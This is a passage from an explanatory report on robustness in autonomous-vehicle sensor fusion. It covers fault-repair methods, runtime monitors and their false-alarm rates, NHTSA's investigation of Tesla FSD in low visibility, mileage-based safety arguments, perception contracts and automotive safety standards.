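| Shared and specific features, on BEVFusion | 68.5 | 69.5 | No noticeable increase |
| SB-BEVFusion | 66.9 | 67.4 | No added modules |
| Post Fusion Stabilizer, on BEVFusion | 69.2 | 69.5 | 70.9 to 76.6 ms |
| BFR, on MoME | 71.2 | 70.7 | 254.5 to 260.3 ms |
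| ModalPatch, average of four detectors | Unchanged | Unchanged | 5.3 to 4.9 frames per second |

The increases do not prove that robustness improves clean accuracy, because some of the methods also add parameters or training time. SB-BEVFusion's clean NDS fell from 70.3 to 69.7 even though its mAP rose. Averages can also hide lower scores on individual faults. Adding BFR to MoME improved the score for only 11 of 21 common corruptions, although most of the losses were below half a point.

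### Tests on the road

Nearly all of this evidence comes from recorded data with simulated faults. Dong and colleagues also collected 200 frames with their own car and ran the Post Fusion Stabilizer on them without retraining. BEVFusion's mAP rose from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. The larger gain at night is encouraging because the darkness was real. But the sample is small, and the car had one camera instead of the six the detector was trained on, so even the daytime images were far from normal conditions.

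The detector's output did not steer the car in that test, and none of the other experiments was closed-loop either. Mohan lists closed-loop autonomy as the next phase of the research behind UP-Fuse. The experiments therefore do not show whether any of these methods prevents crashes. The fault-injection method used on Apollo could measure this directly, by running the same scenarios and sensor faults with and without a repair module and counting violations.

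## Can a system notice that its inputs are corrupted and respond safely?

A car that cannot repair a bad input can still avoid harm by slowing down or stopping, if it detects the problem in time. A runtime monitor is software that checks for such problems while the car is driving.

The simplest runtime monitor is a health check on each sensor. It tests whether data arrives on time and in the right format, and whether values such as image brightness or the number of LiDAR points are normal. This catches a dead camera or a cut cable, but it misses a LiDAR that has rotated on its mount, because the scan itself is normal. It would also have missed the A320's two frozen sensors, whose readings looked normal.

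Another kind of monitor measures how unfamiliar an input is. A common method stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of a network's features on the training data. For a new feature vector z, it then computes

distance = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

A monitor can measure how far an input is from the training data. For a single number, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If training scans contain 30,000 LiDAR points on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000, a scan with 20,000 points is five standard deviations below the mean. But a corrupted input can still resemble the training data. If the LiDAR gets no return from a black car, the scan looks like one of an empty road, which is common in the training data. The monitor can also raise an alarm over an unusual scene that the detector handles correctly.

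### When every model misses the same sign

A third method runs several models on the same data and measures how much their outputs differ. Vassilev and colleagues, at the US standards agency NIST, tested it with five image detectors and a car approaching a stop sign. At each distance, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence values. If three detectors give 0.9 and two find nothing, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44, a clear warning. If all five miss the sign, both numbers are zero and the method gives no warning.

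The simulated car drove at 30 miles per hour. The test required the mean to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's calculated stopping distance, and to stay at least that high. The researchers ran 972 scenarios with different weather, light and obstructions, then 1,056 that included harsher conditions. Of the weather and light settings, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect.

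The models often disagreed too late to help. In three of the four cases that the paper describes from the first set, their mean confidence was practically zero at the stopping distance. Confidence values cannot be negative, so all five must have been close to zero, and the models can hardly have disagreed at that point. The wide disagreement that the paper reports must have developed later, when the car no longer had room for a comfortable stop.

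The researchers also recorded two approaches on a real road, with a person partly blocking the sign and a human driver in control. At 10 miles per hour, the mean confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, and disagreement rose sharply, which a monitor could have detected. At 25 miles per hour, all five models gave confidence near zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres. The mean confidence did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres from the sign.

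Vassilev and colleagues describe low confidence combined with low disagreement as a critical indicator of systemic failure. This works in an experiment, where the researchers know a sign is present, but on the road the ensemble also produces low confidence and low disagreement when there is no sign. A map of permanent stop signs could help distinguish the two cases, but this would not work for pedestrians. All five models also used the same camera and training dataset, so they were likely to share some weaknesses.

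### Which sensor is wrong?

Comparing different kinds of sensor avoids some of these shared weaknesses. Suppose the LiDAR puts a car at 45 metres and the camera puts it at 40. The difference between the readings is the difference between their errors:

45 − 40 = e_L − e_C = 5

If a LiDAR reading is 5 metres higher than the corresponding camera reading, the LiDAR may be 5 metres too high, the camera 5 metres too low, or both may be partly wrong. Comparing the readings reveals a fault but cannot identify the faulty sensor, because the difference between them is not enough to work out each sensor's error.

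A radar reading of 40 metres agrees with the camera and disagrees with the LiDAR. This still leaves three possible explanations: only the LiDAR is faulty, the camera and radar are faulty in the same way, or all three are faulty. If each sensor is faulty 1 time in 1,000 and faults are independent, the first explanation is at least 1,000 times as likely as the second. But faults can share a cause, as they did when majority voting failed on the A320. If 1 per cent of camera and radar faults have a common cause that makes both err in the same way, the first explanation is only about 100 times as likely as the second.

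Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, extend this reasoning to whole perception systems. Their diagnostic graph links the results of many checks to the faults that could explain them. Some of their algorithms search for faults logically consistent with the results, some calculate probabilities, and others learn from examples. Antonante and colleagues also derive limits on which faults such checks can identify. They tested the algorithms on Baidu's Apollo software in a driving simulator, where the algorithms did better than the baseline methods and added very little computing time.

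Comparisons over time add further evidence. In the earlier distance example, the gap between the camera and LiDAR readings had a standard deviation of 2.06 metres, which led to frequent false alarms. If the monitor averages ten readings with independent errors, the standard deviation falls to

2.06 / √10 ≈ 0.65 metres

A 5-metre gap is then almost eight standard deviations, so false alarms practically disappear. At ten readings a second, this adds a delay of about a second.

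Movement can also expose a misalignment. If a LiDAR has turned by 2 degrees, a stationary object straight ahead appears 1.4 metres to one side at 40 metres and 0.7 metres to that side at 20 metres. If the sensor approaches at 10 metres per second, the object seems to drift sideways at 0.35 metres per second. A tracker could mistake one object's drift for real movement, but all stationary objects would show a matching drift.

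Checks over time miss objects that the system has never detected. For example, a rule that confidence must not fall as the car approaches would have caught the reversal in NIST's slower road test, but not the failure at 25 miles per hour, where confidence started near zero and then rose, much as it does on a normal approach to a distant sign.

### Tracing a failure to a module

Even when the sensors work, any of the software modules that process their data may be at fault. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues described IRCA, a method for finding the faulty module. IRCA starts from a recorded failure, such as a missing pedestrian. It replaces one module's output with the correct output, reruns the scenario and checks whether the failure disappears. It uses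 a map of the connections between modules to rule out whole branches at a time.

The researchers tested IRCA on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation. They reproduced seven groups of real faults that developers had reported, then injected other faults into individual modules. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R), calculated here for the modules that each method blames:

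F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Faults | IRCA | AID | DVCA | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.4% | 75.0% | 67.2% | 47.2% |
| One injected | 96.7% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Several injected | 88.6% | 63.6% | 57.3% | 59.6% |

The three older methods do well with a single fault, but when there are several, they often find one and miss the rest. DVCA, for instance, stops searching once it finds what appears to be the cause.

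IRCA's score for real faults is high partly because the scoring is generous. When several branches have failed, correcting any one of them may restore the missing object, so there can be more than one correct answer. The main score compares IRCA's answer with the correct answer it most resembles. In the camera-LiDAR version of Autoware, IRCA scored 97.5 per cent this way, but 78.3 per cent when the score counted all the faulty modules in every branch. An engineer who repairs only the branch that IRCA identifies may make the failure disappear but leave the car dependent on that branch alone.

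Some individual cases are more informative than the scores. In one, Autoware missed a traffic cone partly because a safety check, the module that validates obstacles, had removed a correct detection. In another, the car stopped in front of a ramp because the planner was also receiving unfiltered LiDAR points and treated the ramp as an obstacle. This error was in a connection between perception and planning, so tests of the object-recognition modules would not have found it.

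Wang and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware and recorded two failures. In one, the system missed a pedestrian standing next to a parked car about 13 metres ahead. Correcting the output of the module that groups LiDAR points into objects made the system detect the pedestrian.

IRCA cannot serve as a live alarm. It requires the correct output, which is not available while the car is moving, and it took an average of three reruns and 4.7 minutes to diagnose a real fault. It is useful for repairing the software before the next drive.

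### Why most alarms can be false

A live monitor has a different problem, which is that faults are rare. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of faulty frames and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of good ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is faulty. In a million frames, 100 are faulty and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. The share of alarms that are correct is

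99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the monitor flags 99 per cent of corrupted frames and 1 per cent of good ones, its errors are independent, and a fault lasts much longer than three frames. The probability that it flags all of any three given frames during the fault is 0.99³, or 97 per cent. The probability that it flags three given good frames is 0.01³, or one in a million.

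But a monitor's errors are often not independent. The low sun that causes a false alarm in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. The last row of the table is for the case where half of all false alarms continue into the next frame.

| Alarm rule | Chance of an alarm during a fault | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 99% | 1% |
| Three frames in a row, independent errors | 97% | 99% |
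| Three frames in a row, clustered false alarms | 97% | 4% |

The filter delays the alarm by at least two frames, or 0.2 seconds, and misses any fault that lasts only one or two frames.

How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on the conditions. If 10 per cent of frames are faulty in thick fog and the monitor performs as well there as elsewhere, 92 per cent of its single-frame alarms in fog are correct. A system that has detected fog can therefore reasonably react to weaker evidence than it would need on a clear day.

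### Slowing, stopping or handing over

When a monitor identifies the faulty sensor, the system can ignore that sensor or reduce its weight in the fusion module. If the remaining sensors are not good enough, the car has to change how it drives. Vassilev and colleagues use this formula for the distance it needs to stop comfortably:

stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

Here, s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the friction between tyre and road. At 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) and a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). If the monitor adds half a second to the reaction time, the car travels another 6.7 metres before it brakes.

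Slowing down can be enough when a sensor still works at short range. If fog limits reliable detection to 30 metres, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 53 km/h on a dry road and 35 km/h on a wet one. The car must slow to that speed before it needs to stop for an obstacle, so the monitor has to detect the fog early.

Stopping altogether is not always safe, because a car that stops in its lane can be in serious danger. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the public reports, so there is no evidence that a sensor fault or a monitor caused them.

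Unnecessary braking is another risk, though it may not be a large one. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

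Handing over to a person takes the most time, and it isn't possible in a driverless car. Vassilev and colleagues give typical human reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 58 metres in two seconds, and a driver who was not watching the road will probably need longer to understand what is happening.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating whether a monitor of this kind failed in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. Tesla introduced software to detect degraded camera performance when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

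The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and now covers nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor that depends on the same cameras as the detector can fail when the detector does.

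Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if it does, it would probably help less in fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

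Outsiders cannot fully assess Tesla's defence because part of it is confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records one response that has no public version. Newsday reports that, in other cases, Tesla has argued that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. But a driver who supervises FSD through a clear windscreen may not realise that glare has blinded a camera, so a general instruction cannot replace a timely warning.

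On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. An engineer would need these figures to calculate the time budget. If recognition took one second, the alert another half second and the driver's reaction two seconds, a car at 65 miles per hour would travel about 100 metres before it began to brake. It would need almost 60 more metres to stop on a dry road.

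In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Without these counts, nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often the monitor fails, because the nine crashes don't reveal how often it worked. NHTSA also believes that crashes could have been under-reported because of limitations Tesla described in its data and labelling.

NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and what trade-offs Tesla found when it tried to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking. If most alerts were false, the change might have made them less annoying, but it would also have made warnings of real danger easier to miss. NHTSA has also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

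The investigation was still open on 6 August 2026, with no finding of a defect. That day, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its requests, including those about the individual crashes, the design of the alerts, photon counting and the radar document (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

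## Can the safety of the whole be argued from evidence about the parts?

The most direct way to find out whether a car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a test fleet would have to go. Their benchmark was the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, a fleet that has had no deaths needs

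n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles to show with confidence C that it is at least that safe. With R = 0.9999999891 and C = 0.95, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

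Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, so its cars have almost certainly now passed the first of these distances, 275 million miles. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in general. But Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so the figures don't show whether the fleet meets Kalra and Paddock's condition of no deaths. Their calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, whereas Waymo keeps updating its software. According to Quartz (2026), analysts add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

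Mileage also accumulates too late to inform the decision to sell a car. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, objected that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is true, but those cars would already be on sale. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. Waymo uses other means to decide whether its software is ready, and describes its mileage as "retrospective validation".

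Engineers can't locate causes from a crash rate either. If it is too high, they still have to find out whether to fix the LiDAR mount, the fusion module or the planner. Testing the parts separately lets them locate the cause. They can also repeat these tests after every update, and concentrate them on hard conditions such as fog instead of waiting for those conditions to occur. The case for using evidence about parts is therefore strong, provided that there is a valid way to infer the safety of the whole system from it. Adding up component scores is not valid, because a better depth model can lead to worse detection.

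### Contracts between parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each part a contract stating that if its input meets a certain condition (the assumption), its output has a certain property (the guarantee). The contracts prove something about the whole system only if each part's guarantee ensures that the next part's assumption holds. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), an early proposal to use this method on systems with neural networks, describes finding suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge.

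Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary one, which its perception system is already tracking. There are three contracts:

1. Sensing: in clear weather, with correct calibration, the LiDAR distance is never wrong by more than 1 metre and the camera distance never by more than 4.
2. Fusion: if the sensing contract holds, the fused distance is never wrong by more than 2 metres.
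3. Control: if the fused distance is never wrong by more than 2 metres and a new reading arrives every 0.1 seconds, the car stops in time.

With the weighted average from the earlier examples, the second contract is easy to prove, because the fused error is at most

0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 4 = 1.18 metres

For the third, suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² and so needs 40 metres to stop, and that the controller brakes at the first reading of 45 metres or less. The previous reading was above 45 metres, so the true distance at that point was above 43 metres. The car covered 2 metres between the two readings. It therefore starts braking more than 41 metres away and stops with more than a metre to spare.

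This proof does not depend on how perception works. It holds for any perception system that stays within the 2-metre bound, so the team that builds the detector can test against that number without running the whole car. But even when the fusion arithmetic and the controller are both correct, a LiDAR reading that is 5 metres too long makes the fused distance 4.7 metres too long. The car may then start braking only 38.3 metres from the other car and hit it at about 4 metres per second.

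With a learned fusion module, the second contract becomes the hardest of the three. Multiplying two weights no longer gives a bound, and the general limits on how much a network can amplify an error are usually too loose to be useful.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The industry partner required that the aircraft never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

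The researchers removed the network from the analysis and modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement as a system with a finite number of states. They then let the network's estimates take any value and computed which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that it rules out no sequence that the controller could safely tolerate. In the coarsest version, with three ranges for position and three for heading, the model of controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had only 7. With 101 ranges for position, the computation took 82 seconds.

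The assumption is less strict than requiring accurate estimates. When the aircraft is well off to one side and also turned sharply towards that side, three of the nine possible estimates are safe. One is correct, one gets the position wrong, and one gets the heading wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would count the last two as errors, though neither leads to a dangerous command.

Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that any perception system that satisfies the assumption keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits. They did not prove that TaxiNet satisfies it, and they call a formal proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and every lighting condition. They instead propose checking the assumption while the aircraft is moving. To estimate how often this check would fail, they measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and ran a probabilistic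 analysis. For both versions of the network that they analysed, the probability of violating the assumption approached 1 as the number of steps increased. The check would therefore keep the modelled aircraft safe, but it would eventually have to interrupt the journey.

### Contracts learned from data

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois works on the missing half, the link between the contract and the real network. In Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that perception may produce there. It has to meet two conditions:

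- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the real estimate lies inside M(x).
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates in M(x) the controller receives.

A very large set is easy to conform to but impossible to prove safe, so Li and colleagues' algorithm narrows the range of environments until it either proves the requirement or finds a case that violates it. They applied it to a vision-based landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres out down to the runway, and to a drone flying through a series of gates. In both cases they found conditions under which the system provably meets its requirement, given a conforming contract, and others that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

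For the landing system, this is already more useful than an average error, because it tells an operator when not to rely on the cameras. But the proof covers only correctness. Li and colleagues estimate conformance by sampling, with a standard inequality:

true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of samples and δ is the accepted risk that the statement is false. With 15,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.01, so if 99.5 per cent of the samples conform, the true share is at least 98.5 per cent. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that were not used to construct the contract, but the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. The difference is probably small for a simple contract.

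A later paper from the group, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), uses contracts to correct errors while the car is driving. It inverts the contract to give the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If an estimate of 45 metres could come from any true distance between 40 and 47 metres, the car behaves as if the distance were 40. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) presents a similar method, which learns how wrong each estimate could be so that the controller can allow for it.

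Miao and colleagues tested the correction on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios, with varied weather including rain and fog, in which a camera-based system had violated safety. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made the corrected journeys only 2.8 per cent longer on average, so the gain did not come from driving timidly. They attribute the other 12 failures to sets that did not always contain the true state. A neural network had learned those sets from data, so the safety argument depends on a second learned component that can be wrong.

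### Where corruption breaks the chain

Each of these arguments depends on assumptions about the input, such as clear weather and correct calibration, and a corrupted sensor may violate them without any sign. A runtime monitor can check for violations, but no monitor detects all of them. Engineers also have to think of an assumption before they can check it. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the environmental factors that matter most. If the experts list rain and fog but not crosstalk from other LiDARs, the contract does not cover crosstalk.

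*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a violated assumption could pass unnoticed through a whole system. After an undetected one-degree drift between camera and LiDAR, the fusion module matches the image of a pedestrian or cyclist to the wrong LiDAR points, and the tracker reports a small margin of error for the resulting position. The predicted paths are then too narrow, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that is riskier than its safety limit allows. The planner's calculation is correct for the figures it receives, so testing the planner would not reveal the problem.

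The other weak point is that the guarantees say "never", while perception tests usually report averages. If a detector's distance estimate is wrong by 0.2 metres in 99 frames and by 30 metres in the hundredth, its average error is 0.5 metres, well below the 2 metres in the example. The braking proof still does not apply to this detector, because the proof assumes a limit on the maximum error.

Statistical guarantees have the same difficulty in a milder form. At ten frames a second, conformance of 98.5 per cent allows a violation about every seven seconds. Kalra and Paddock's formula, applied to frames, requires about 30,000 independent frames without a violation to show 99.99 per cent conformance. That test is feasible, but 99.99 per cent conformance still allows a violation every 17 minutes on average. Many of these would be harmless single frames, but others would come in clusters.

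The percentage also depends on the mix of conditions in the sample. If fog makes up 0.1 per cent of the frames, a perception system can violate its contract in every foggy frame and still satisfy it in 99.9 per cent of frames overall. A separate requirement for fog would expose this failure.

### When one module's failure makes another's more likely

Since absolute bounds are so hard to establish, engineers often combine failure rates instead. Suppose perception detects a hazard too late with probability m. The driving policy, the software that decides how the car responds, fails with probability p₀ after timely detection and p₁ after late detection. The probability that a hazard ends in a failure is

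(1 − m) × p₀ + m × p₁

A test of perception measures m, and a test of the policy with perfect object lists measures p₀, but neither measures p₁. The table shows how much the system's safety depends on p₁ when m is 1 in 1,000 and p₀ is 1 in a million.

| Policy failures after late detection (p₁) | Failures per hazard |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

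Both modules have identical test results in all three rows. Rain can delay detection and lengthen the stopping distance at the same time. Multiplying the average m by the average p₁ then gives too low a figure, as it does for two sensors that are weak in the same fog.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, which Strigini co-wrote, includes this dependence in a model of 9,100 hours of driving, about a year of continuous driving. The modelled car moves at random between eight states, such as driving fast on open road with a hazard ahead. The researchers took the rates of movement between states from recordings of human drivers, and varied the failure rates that they could not measure.

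The probability of a serious accident over the whole period was 0.1 per cent when perception missed 1 hazard in 1,000 and only late detection could cause accidents. It was 1.2 per cent when perception was perfect and the policy had a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. When both kinds of failure were combined, making the policy up to 1,000 times as likely to fail after late detection hardly changed the result. The researchers conclude that the probability of an accident depends mainly on how often the policy fails after timely detection.

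This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The perception figure is a probability per hazard and the policy figure is a rate over time, so the 100-fold difference between them means little. If the policy rates are per hour, like the other rates in the paper, even the highest rate after late detection, 0.001, produces a crash in only about 1 of 60,000 late detections when the danger lasts a minute. Nascimento and colleagues' results for delayed information suggest that late detection is much more dangerous than that. In the combined runs, the model also could not produce a crash before the late detection occurred.

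The model is more convincing as a tool for identifying which numbers matter. The researchers recommend using it early in a design to divide an allowable failure probability between subsystems, and they acknowledge that some of its inputs may be impossible to measure accurately. Measuring p₁ instead of assuming it would require testing the policy on object lists with realistic delays and faults, and fault injection already provides such tests.

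### What the standards ask for

Four standards shape how carmakers argue for safety. Two of them rely heavily on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

| Standard | Subject | For the parts | For the whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Derive hardware and software requirements from the vehicle's safety goals, then verify them | Classify hazards, set safety goals and validate them in the vehicle |
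| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault, such as a camera that cannot cope with low sun | Find the conditions that trigger errors and test sensors and algorithms under them | Show that the remaining risk is acceptable in known and unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Set safety requirements for the AI and its data, and supply evidence that it meets them | Connect that evidence to the vehicle's safety requirements |
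| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Justify claims about sensors, perception and machine learning | Build a safety case for the vehicle and keep it up to date in service |

ISO 26262 grades a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent it. The grade, from A to D, determines how strict the requirements on the parts are. The standard also lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car in prose, and the carmaker has to check that they hold, as in assume-guarantee reasoning but without a mathematical proof.

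All four standards therefore connect the parts to the vehicle, and a good component score is not sufficient under any of them. An engineer who follows ISO 21448 should ask how a low sun affects a camera that has no defect. That question was missing from older safety practice, which concentrated on things that break.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compared the standards with five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They found that ISO 26262 covers none of the five and UL 4600 covers all of them, but concluded that even together the standards do not cover the weaknesses fully. They also object that separate analyses of safety and security miss failures that involve both, such as when a sticker makes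 a network overlook a vehicle.

Their own procedure, which combines the two analyses, assumes that the perception module takes only camera images as input, so it leaves out errors that arise when a fusion module combines several sensors.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* makes a more basic criticism, that the standards are guardrails for manufacturers and leave open how to prove a vehicle safe enough for public roads. A manufacturer can document every step and still have no figure for how often corrupted LiDAR data will make the vehicle's planner choose an unsafe path.

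### Is safety a property of the parts at all?

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* argues that the safety of a system cannot be inferred from evidence about its parts, because safety is an emergent property that arises from how the parts interact in a particular setting. Nobody can tell whether a valve is safe by examining only the valve, because that depends on the plant around it. Likewise, a detector's brief misses may be harmless in a delivery robot at walking pace and fatal in a fast car. Leveson therefore recommends starting with the losses to avoid, working out which actions of the system could lead to them, and only then setting requirements for the parts.

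Engineers who build safety cases from component evidence can accept almost all of this. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived what perception must do from a limit on the whole aircraft, and their industry partner uses the results to help write requirements for the network. The 2-metre bound in the braking example also came from the car's speed and brakes, and would be different for another car. Evidence that a part meets a requirement can count towards the safety of the whole if that requirement came from an analysis of the whole. On this view, Leveson's argument rules out certifying a detector as safe in general but still allows a contract for its use in one vehicle.

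The reply is good for the connections that the proof's model contains, but real systems have others. In the Autoware test where a car stopped in front of a ramp, the planner received unfiltered LiDAR points as well as the object list. The car would still have stopped even if a contract for the object list had been correct, proved and fully tested.
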